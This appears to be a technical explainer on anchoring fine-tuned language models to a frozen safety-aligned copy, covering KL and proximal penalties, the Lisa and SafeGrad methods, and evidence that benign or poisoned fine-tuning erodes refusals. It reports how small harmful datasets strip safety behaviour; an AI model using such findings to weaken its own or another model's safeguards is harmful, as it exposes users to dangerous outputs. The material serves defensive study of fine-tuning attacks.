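# Anchoring fine-tuned language models to the safety-aligned model's outputs and hidden states

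## What does anchoring to the aligned model mean, and what is it meant to prevent?

Anchoring is a way of fine-tuning a language model so that it keeps its existing safety behaviour. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it better at summarising conversations or solving school mathematics problems. This can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the dataset contains nothing harmful. Anchoring adds a term or a constraint to the training that limits how much the model can differ from a frozen copy made before fine-tuning.

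### From next-token prediction to refusals

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate an answer, the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model processes the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The unembedding layer turns the final hidden state into a score for each vocabulary token, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

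A language model trained on huge amounts of text can continue almost any document, including harmful ones. Developers then give it safety training, in which they train it on example answers that show the behaviour they want, usually followed by reinforcement learning or a related method based on human preferences. The most visible result is that the model refuses harmful requests, in formulaic wording. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Here, "aligned model" means the model after safety training and before the fine-tuning in question.

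Supervised fine-tuning starts from the aligned model and a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ with target responses $y$. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the $t$-th token of the target, given the prompt $x$ and the target's earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. A target token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens rather than from tokens it generated itself.

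Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns an update for selected layers as the product of two thin matrices, so it usually trains less than 1% of the parameters.

If $D$ contains only arithmetic, this loss does not measure how the model responds to requests for malware. Many settings of the weights fit the arithmetic about equally well but produce different responses to such requests, and the loss does not favor the settings under which the model still refuses.

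### What harmless data does to refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the shares to 91.8% and 80.0%, but anyone can cause the smaller increases by accident. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made this accidental damage worse.

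Both models are now old, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the finding on two models from 2024 and found a much larger effect with much less data. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 75.4% of the HEx-PHI prompts, up from 6.2%. The training was harsh, though. The same run cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and training on 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, close to guessing. Some of the 75.4% therefore probably reflects general damage to the model. Fine-tuning with LoRA did no harm with 100 examples but a good deal with 5,000.

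| Model | Benign data and method | Harmful answers before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, OpenAI's fine-tuning service | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca, all weights | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Samsum (conversation summaries) | 1.5% | 23.4% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5% | 3.3% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
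| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Samsum | 1.8% | 2.0% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |
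| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% | Guo and colleagues |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. Llama-2 lost much of its safety after fine-tuning on the same summaries that barely changed Gemma.

The loss of safety appears even milder in models from 2025. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on mathematics, science and reading questions with checkable answers. After each of five epochs, they gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts and scored the answers with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs, then less common. By the end, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers about as often as they had before fine-tuning,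 while Llama-3.2-1B gave them more often. Qwen3-4B, which had started with a high rate of harmful answers, gave fewer.

So benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals but doesn't always do so, and a test of an anchoring method provides little evidence unless the same training does some damage without the anchor. Anchoring also preserves the aligned model's faults. In the Qwen3-4B case, a strong anchor might well have kept the model at its worse starting point.

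Selecting safer training data or adding examples of safe behaviour reduces harmful answers, but neither measure restored the aligned model's behaviour in the following tests. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. The share of harmful answers still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 examples chosen at random. In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into Alpaca, which at best lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 31.8% to 19.7%, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. They suggested examining regularised fine-tuning, the broader class of methods that includes anchoring, as an alternative.

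An experiment by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gives a more direct reason to expect anchoring to work. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the original answers with ones the model had generated itself. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. A model already gives its own answers high probability, so training on them should change it little. The result fits the idea that fine-tuning makes a model more harmful by moving it away from the aligned model, although the evidence comes from a single small model.

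Researchers disagree about the mechanism. The 2023 paper suggested forgetting, or a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, while the 2024 paper attributed much of the problem to changes in the first few tokens of the response. The problem also occurs outside chatbots. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that after benign fine-tuning, the safety classifier Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, though the test used only 20 prompts.

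### The general objective

Most anchoring methods are versions of one formula:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} d(\theta, \theta_{\text{ref}};\, x)$$

The reference model, with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the aligned model. The function $d$ measures drift, the difference between the fine-tuned model and the reference model, on a prompt $x$. $P$ is the set of anchor prompts, and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large $\lambda$ keeps the model almost unchanged on the anchor prompts and may prevent it from learning the task. The two models are identical when training begins, so a squared distance or a KL divergence (a non-symmetric measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) starts at zero with zero gradient. The penalty therefore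 has no effect until the task loss has changed the model.

To turn the formula into a method, a developer must first decide whether to compare the models' output probabilities, usually with the KL divergence, their hidden states, or their weights. Comparing weights removes the prompts from the formula. The developer must also decide where to make the comparison, such as at every token of a response or only some, and at one layer or several. For outputs, teacher forcing keeps this simple because both models can process the same prompt and response while the penalty adds up the differences at each position. The remaining choices are the anchor prompts, which could be the task data, harmful requests, or something unrelated to either, and the value of $\lambda$, which can stay fixed or change during training.

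Two recent methods make these decisions very differently. Hossain and colleagues compare hidden states at the last token of the prompt, at a few chosen layers, on a separate set of 80 harmful and harmless prompts. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) instead compares output distributions on the fine-tuning data itself. It weights the task loss by $1-\beta$ and the KL term by $\beta$, and raises $\beta$ when a risk predictor rates a batch of training examples as dangerous. Both methods penalise departure from a frozen model, but they could easily preserve different behaviours. For example, a penalty on arithmetic prompts constrains the answers to arithmetic, but experiments are needed to show whether it also protects refusals.

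### Benign and poisoned fine-tuning

Much of the evidence on anchoring comes from studies of poisoned fine-tuning, in which someone has mixed harmful requests with compliant answers into the task data, deliberately or through carelessness. The usual setting is a company that fine-tunes its model on whatever customers upload. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes both poisoned and benign fine-tuning by the harmful share $p$ of the dataset. Benign fine-tuning, where the data contain no harmful examples, is the case $p = 0$, and on this view a defence built for poisoned data is a candidate for benign data too.

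There is also the practical reason that benign data sometimes do too little damage to test a defence, while poisoned data do enough for differences between methods to show. Huang and colleagues report that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on SST2, a set of film-review sentences with sentiment labels, hardly changed the share of harmful answers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B lost substantial safety after fine-tuning on GSM8K and more after fine-tuning on harmful data.

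Results from training on harmful examples are weaker evidence about training on clean data than the formula $p = 0$ suggests. Harmful examples directly train the model to give harmful answers, and they also lower its loss on harmful answers it has never seen. Training on SST2 slightly raised that loss. It is encouraging when a method withstands training on harmful examples, because that is the harder test, but the method may restrict the model more than a user with clean data needs and reduce its accuracy on the task for no benefit.

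Some defences also depend on detecting harmful data. The method of Goel and colleagues relaxes its penalty on batches that look safe, which should be nearly all batches in benign fine-tuning. They also tested it on benign data, as any method of this kind requires. We therefore treat results on poisoned data as indirect evidence about benign fine-tuning.

### How researchers count harmful answers

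The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). For a set $H$ of harmful test prompts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of prompts in } H \text{ whose answer the judge rates harmful}}{|H|}$$

The name "attack success rate" (ASR) comes from security research, and papers use it even when there is no attack. Harmful score (HS) usually means the same share, often judged by a classifier trained on the safety dataset BeaverTails, but usage varies. Goel and colleagues report both measures on HEx-PHI after harmful fine-tuning. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ASR is 97.3% and the HS is 0.818, so their HS evidently measures something else. In the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, "harmfulness score" is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

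The judge used to score a model's answers matters more than the score's label. The simplest judges search for set phrases, but fine-tuning changes a model's phrasing. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a language model as judge because phrase matching misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and the number it misses varies by model. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), harmful fine-tuning sharply reduced refusals, while a keyword-based harm score stayed level or fell for several methods.

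Trained classifiers can also fail. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models tuned on multiple-choice questions would answer a harmful request with a single letter, and that Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Even on coherent text, its verdicts did not match those of a second judge that checks only whether the model complied, and a model can comply with a request and still produce something harmless.

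Harmfulness measurements also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times, changing only the seed, and after four epochs the measured share of harmful answers ranged from 73% to 82%. A gap of a few points between two anchoring methods, each trained once, could therefore be due to chance alone.

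## How does a KL penalty keep the model's outputs close to the aligned model's?

A KL penalty measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have drifted from the aligned model's. It compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, so the loss rises when a refusal becomes less likely, even if the model has not yet given a harmful answer.

### The divergence at one token and over a response

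For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a vocabulary $V$, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v\in V}P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Each token contributes the logarithm of its probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$, weighted by its probability under $P$. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the distributions are identical. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually gives a different number.

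For a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the penalty adds up the divergences at all positions:

$$d(\theta,\theta_{\text{ref}};x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Some implementations then divide the penalty by the number of tokens so that long responses do not dominate the batch. Either way, every position in a response has the same weight. In a 200-token answer, a harmless change of style that adds 0.01 nats per token adds 2 nats in total, which can exceed the penalty at the one token where the model switches from refusing to complying.

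### A worked example

Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the first token of the answer has only three possible values: refuse, comply and other. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. After some fine-tuning, the new model gives them 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The two divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{ref}\,\|\,\text{fine-tuned})=0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.30}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.60}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 0.83$$

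$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{fine-tuned}\,\|\,\text{ref})=0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.90}+0.60\ln\tfrac{0.60}{0.05}+0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.05}\approx 1.23$$

The large positive term in the first line, 0.99, comes from the refusals the model has lost, and the one in the second line, 1.49, comes from the compliance it has gained.

Training uses the gradient of the penalty rather than its value. Write $p_i$ for the reference probabilities, $q_i$ for the fine-tuned ones and $z_i$ for the scores (logits) from the unembedding layer, so that $q_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Only the part $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$ of the first divergence depends on the fine-tuned model, and its derivative is simple:

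$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_i}=q_i-p_i$$

In the example, this gives $(-0.60, +0.55, +0.05)$. Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the score for refusing and lowers the other two. Backpropagation then computes the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights, which is multiplied by the penalty strength $\lambda$ and added to the gradient of the task loss.

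The second divergence has a less tidy gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_i}=q_i\left(\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right)$$

Here it equals about $(-0.70, +0.75, -0.05)$. It also pushes towards refusal, slightly harder, but it raises the score for "other", even though "other" is already twice as likely as under the reference model. This happens because compliance has become twelve times as likely, which makes a doubling a below-average increase.

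The table shows the fine-tuned model from the start of training to almost complete compliance. "Push" is the size of the upward correction to the score for refusing, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

| Fine-tuned model (refuse, comply, other) | KL(ref‖fine-tuned) | Push | KL(fine-tuned‖ref) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85, 0.09, 0.06 | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
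| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.001, 0.998, 0.001 | 6.17 | 0.90 | 2.98 | 0.01 |

At the start of training, shown in the first row, the penalty and its push back towards the reference are both zero. For small changes, both divergences are close to $\tfrac12\sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2/p_i$, so doubling a small change roughly quadruples the penalty and doubles the push.

After large changes, the push from KL(ref‖fine-tuned) keeps growing towards its limit of 0.90, while the push from KL(fine-tuned‖ref) almost vanishes. This is because the second formula multiplies each correction by the model's current probability, and the probability of refusing is now tiny. A penalty that uses the second direction therefore has to stop the loss of refusals early, since it does little to restore them once they are completely lost.

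The gradient also shows where training comes to rest. Suppose poisoned data contain this very request with "comply" as the target, and the penalty is $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{ref}\,\|\,\text{fine-tuned})$ at the same token. If the model can set the three probabilities freely, the gradients cancel at

$$q=\frac{e_y+\lambda p}{1+\lambda}$$

where $e_y$ gives probability 1 to the target token. This is a weighted average of the training label and the reference distribution. With $\lambda=1$, the model ends up refusing 45% of the time, and with $\lambda=9$ it refuses 81% of the time. Benign data contain no such example. If the anchor prompts are dangerous requests, the task loss and the penalty then conflict only through the weights they share, and a weaker penalty may be enough.

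### Which kind of change each direction penalises

In knowledge distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Papers on distillation call KL(teacher‖student) the forward KL and KL(student‖teacher) the reverse KL. In anchoring, the reference model acts as the teacher. As *E²-OPSD* (2026) explains, the forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability for something the teacher would produce approaches zero, while the reverse KL grows without limit as the teacher's probability for something the student produces approaches zero.

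The choice between forward and reverse KL matters for safety. Suppose the reference model complies with a request once in a million attempts, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusing from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises the probability of complying by the same amount. The forward KL is about 0.05 nats, because the fine-tuned model still refuses most of the time. The reverse KL is about 0.49 nats, nearly ten times as much. Reverse KL is therefore far more sensitive to a small amount of behaviour that the aligned model almost never showed.

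Two recent methods for safety training choose the reverse KL for this kind of reason. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that safety only requires the student to avoid answers that violate the policy, not to cover every plausible answer of the teacher. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, argue that the reverse KL suits refusals because it drives the student towards one clear way of refusing. But both methods teach a model to refuse more than it did before, whereas anchoring aims to keep existing behaviour. An aligned model may explain a refusal, suggest an alternative or answer the safe part of a question. Forward KL protects that variety better because it heavily penalises dropping any common kind of answer.

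The direction of the KL penalty determines which departures from the reference model it penalizes least, but the choice hardly matters while the departures are small and involve no very rare tokens. The textbook picture of the two directions can mislead here. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates it by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The forward KL spreads the curve over all the peaks, and the reverse KL concentrates it on one. The results differ because a single bell curve cannot match the target. A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its reference, so it can match the reference perfectly and moves away only because doing so lowers the task loss.

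*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) mathematically analyzes simple distributions like the three-way one above. It finds that both directions of the KL should eventually reach the same target, but that the reverse KL moves probability more aggressively on the way. The third row of the table is consistent with this, but in the last row the reverse KL moves the scores much less.

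The KL direction in a paper's formula may not be the one its method uses. Goel and colleagues, whose method raises the penalty on risky batches, write KL(fine-tuned‖ref) in their main text, but their appendix, which describes the actual computation from stored reference outputs, gives KL(ref‖fine-tuned).

### Who writes the text on which the models are compared?

The formula for a whole response is evaluated on a response $y$, and the source of $y$ can be chosen separately from the direction of the KL divergence. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) gives both directions for dataset text and for text that the student generates.

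Comparing the models on dataset text takes the least compute. The developer already has the text, and the reference model's outputs on it never change, so the developer can compute and store them all in a single pass before training. However, this compares the models only in situations that occur in the dataset. If the anchor text for a dangerous request is a refusal, both models are continuing a refusal from the second token on. They may agree almost perfectly there and still differ in what they would write after an opening such as "Sure, here is".

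If the reference model generates the responses, the comparison covers text the aligned model would produce. The developer can generate this text once, before training. If the model in training generates the responses, the developer has to keep regenerating them as the weights change, which is slow, but they include any new kinds of output the model has begun to produce.

There is also a mathematical reason to compute each direction of the divergence on responses from a particular model. The forward divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses equals the sum of per-token forward divergences, averaged over responses that the reference model generates. The reverse divergence equals the sum of per-token reverse divergences, averaged over responses from the model in training. Other pairings, including all those with dataset text, still give a usable penalty that is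 zero when the models agree, but its value is not the divergence between their distributions over complete responses.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the KL direction and the source of the training text separately in distillation experiments that included arithmetic puzzles. Students trained with forward KL were clearly more likely to find a correct answer within ten attempts than those trained with reverse KL, though accuracy on the first attempt was similar. On puzzles harder than those in training, using text written by the student gave 10–15% higher accuracy than using text from elsewhere, with either KL direction. Because these students were learning a skill they lacked rather than keeping refusals they already had, the result only makes it plausible that the source of the text also matters for keeping refusals, particularly for requests unlike the anchor prompts.

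*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model on text it has written itself, comparing its outputs with those of a frozen copy. The frozen copy gets an extra instruction that makes it refuse harmful requests more readily. The method is almost the same as anchoring, but the target is a safer version of the model, so the penalty is not zero when training begins.

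### From reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning

The KL penalty came to safety-preserving fine-tuning from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model generates answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, scores them. An early example with language models is the work of Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who credit earlier papers by Jaques and colleagues for the idea. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. From each answer's score $r(x,y)$ they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model $\rho$:

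$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The scoring model is reliable only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the fine-tuned model can earn high scores with incoherent text. The KL term was added for this reason, not for safety. It kept the model's outputs within the range where the scores were reliable, and kept the stories coherent and on topic.

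The formula uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model has generated, so it needs no sum over the vocabulary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this token-by-token log-ratio as the usual estimate of the KL divergence. In the worked example, the log-ratio is about $-1.10$ if the model draws "refuse", $2.48$ if it draws "comply" and $0.69$ if it draws "other". The average of these values, weighted by the model's own probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, is 1.23, which equals KL(fine-tuned‖ref).

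This shortcut does not work with supervised fine-tuning on dataset text. The task loss at a target token is $-\ln\pi_\theta(y_t)$, and adding the penalty $\lambda\ln\big(\pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big)$ gives $-(1-\lambda)\ln\pi_\theta(y_t)$ plus a constant. The reference model appears only in the constant, so it does not affect the gradient, and the penalty only scales down the task loss, as a lower learning rate would. A supervised method that uses dataset text therefore has to compare the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, or at least over more than the target token.

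Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, made this full comparison using only benign data. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics and programming problems, with a KL(fine-tuned‖ref) penalty at every position. They then measured how much the models' scores changed on tests of refusal, truthfulness, bias, instruction-following and other behaviour. The average change was 4.68 percentage points without the penalty, and fell to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points at penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50.

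On clean data, the penalty keeps the model's behaviour close to the aligned model's, even well beyond the training tasks. It reduced improvements as well as damage. Each configuration was trained only once, so the steady decline across the 112 combined measurements is more convincing than any single measurement.

### Does matching probabilities teach more than refusal examples?

A developer who has a set of dangerous requests could also train the model on written refusals to them, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, argue that this wastes information, because the loss treats one token as correct at each position and every alternative as equally wrong. The aligned model's distribution also shows how acceptable each alternative is, so *SafeGrad* instead minimises KL(ref‖fine-tuned) on the safety prompts.

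*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for training on a teacher's full probabilities, and traces it to older work on knowledge distillation. Its method starts from a model without safety training and also filters harmful examples out of the user's data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the KL term.

In the worked example, if the written refusal has "refuse" as its first token, the cross-entropy gradient for the reference model itself is $(-0.10, +0.05, +0.05)$. Refusal training therefore pushes even an undamaged model to refuse more often, whereas the KL penalty leaves it unchanged. The two methods are closer when the reference model writes the training answers. If those answers are sampled at random and include its occasional compliance, the cross-entropy gradients at a given position average to exactly $q-p$, the gradient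 of the KL penalty. The KL penalty gives this average directly, while sampled text approaches it only over many examples, so the penalty's advantage should be greatest when examples are few.

The experiment by Yi and colleagues fits that prediction. They used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B, a Google model from 2025, for ten epochs on a poisoned dataset of 900 examples from the film-review set SST2 and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the fine-tuned models 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Without any defence, the harmful score was 51.0%.

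With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6% for the KL penalty and 31.5% for ordinary refusal training. With 20 to 200 examples, the KL penalty's score was only slightly lower, between 3.5% and 3.9%. Refusal training needed at least 100 examples to reach comparable safety. The 27-point gap at ten examples is much larger than the differences between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues found in their own fine-tuning experiments.

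This is not a test of the KL penalty alone, because both versions also used gradient projection, which removes the part of the task update that works against the safety objective. Results from a second comparison suggest that projection contributed a great deal. Its scores match those the paper reports for data with 20% harmful examples:

| Training on data with 20% harmful examples | Harmful score |
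|---|---|
| No defence | 54.1% |
| Refusal examples mixed into the task data | 32.7% |
| Refusal training with gradient projection | 11.7% |
| KL penalty with gradient projection | 4.4% |

Accuracy on the sentiment task was within a point of 94% in all four cases. None of them used a KL penalty without projection, so it is unknown how much safety the penalty would preserve by itself. The KL penalty with projection used about twice as much GPU memory and time as refusal training with projection, mainly because the reference model also has to process the safety prompts.

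The source of the refusals also complicates the comparison. The safety examples came from an enriched version of BeaverTails rather than from Gemma, so refusal training had to teach the model someone else's wording, while the KL penalty only had to preserve the model's own. Fraser and colleagues had found that benign training data does much less damage when the model wrote the answers itself, and something similar may hold for refusals. Training on refusals written by Gemma would show how much of the gap between the two methods comes from matching the full distribution and how much from the familiar wording.

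## Is it enough to keep the weights close?

A KL penalty needs anchor prompts and the reference model's outputs on them. A developer can avoid both by penalising changes to the weights themselves. The usual choice is the proximal penalty, which grows with the squared distance from the aligned model's weights:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

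The squared distance is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights, and $\rho$ is the penalty strength. The gradient of the penalty is $\rho(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, so the penalty pulls each weight towards its old value in proportion to how far it has moved. Training converges where this pull balances the task gradient. If the task gradient for some weight has size 0.02 at that point, the weight has moved by 0.02 when $\rho=1$ and by 0.002 when $\rho=10$.

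The penalty is cheap, because computing it takes a subtraction per trained weight and no second model has to process any text.

### Lisa

In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used proximal terms to defend against poisoned fine-tuning. They took Llama-2-7B without Meta's safety training and aligned it on safe examples from BeaverTails. The aligned model still gave harmful answers to 33.9% of the test prompts. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples, 90% of them film reviews from SST2 and 10% harmful, which raised the share of harmful answers to 51.6%.

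The starting point was to alternate 500 steps on safety data with 500 on user data, which gave a harmful score of 46.0%. But safety steps use the provider's computing time, and with only 100 of them in every 1,000 steps, the score was 48.4%, little better than with no defence.

To find out why, they measured how far the weights moved between the end of one phase and the end of the next. This drift was smallest when safety data received 900 of every 1,000 steps, and that run also had the lowest loss on the safety data. They conjectured that a long phase on user data moves the weights to values that suit only the user data. The comparison cannot establish this, because the run with the least drift also had the most safety training.

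Lisa (short for "lazy safety alignment") keeps the cheap schedule and adds a proximal term to each phase. Write $f$ for the loss on the safety data and $h$ for the loss on the user data. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Starting from the weights $\theta_t$, train for 100 steps on $f(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2$. Call the result $\tilde\theta_{t+1}$.
2. Train for 900 steps on $h(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\tilde\theta_{t+1}\|^2$. The result, $\theta_{t+1}$, starts the next cycle.

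The anchor therefore moves. Each phase keeps the weights near where the other phase ended, and neither is tied to the original aligned model. Over many cycles, the weights can move far from that model in small steps, with only the safety data to restore the aligned behaviour.

With 10% harmful data, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 49.0% to 36.3%, close to the 33.9% before fine-tuning, and accuracy on the film reviews fell by only one point. On school mathematics (GSM8K), Lisa lowered Llama-2's harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8%, but accuracy fell further than on the film reviews, from 22.1% to 17.9%. Mistral-7B became more accurate on GSM8K with Lisa.

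Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the method. If training solves each phase exactly, the phase ends where the gradient of its loss balances the proximal pull. Adding the two conditions gives

$$\nabla f(\tilde\theta_{t+1})+\nabla h(\theta_{t+1})=-\rho\,(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

Once the weights stop changing from one cycle to the next, the right-hand side is zero and the two gradients cancel. By the theorem, this happens under some technical assumptions if $\rho$ is larger than a constant $L$ that limits how quickly the gradients can change. This stability doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests. The loss $h$ includes the harmful examples, so a model at a stable compromise between $f$ and $h$ may still answer dangerous requests. In practice, training also runs for a fixed number of steps instead of solving each phase.

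An ablation separated the two ingredients. The averages below cover clean data and four harmful shares from 5% to 30%:

| Training on SST2 | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation without a proximal term | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Lisa | 39.6% | 94.8% |
| Proximal term without safety data | 32.5% | 87.0% |

The proximal term produced most of the safety benefit, and the safest version used it without any safety data. But that version also learned the film reviews less well, and it presumably learned less from the harmful examples for the same reason.

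### From distance to behaviour

Whether a small distance protects refusals depends on how the weights affect the outputs. Write $\Delta\theta=\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the change in the weights, and consider the KL divergence from the reference model on a set of prompts $P$. The divergence and its slope are both zero when $\Delta\theta=0$, so for small changes the leading term is quadratic:

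$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

The matrix $F$ of second derivatives is the average of $-\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, over the prompts and the reference model's own answers. Because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1, this equals

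$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x\in P,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

which is the Fisher information on those prompts. For a small step, $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$ is roughly the average squared change in the log-probability of the aligned model's answers.

The proximal penalty is the same expression with $F$ replaced by $\rho$ times the identity matrix. It would match the KL penalty if moving the weights a given distance changed the answers equally in every direction.

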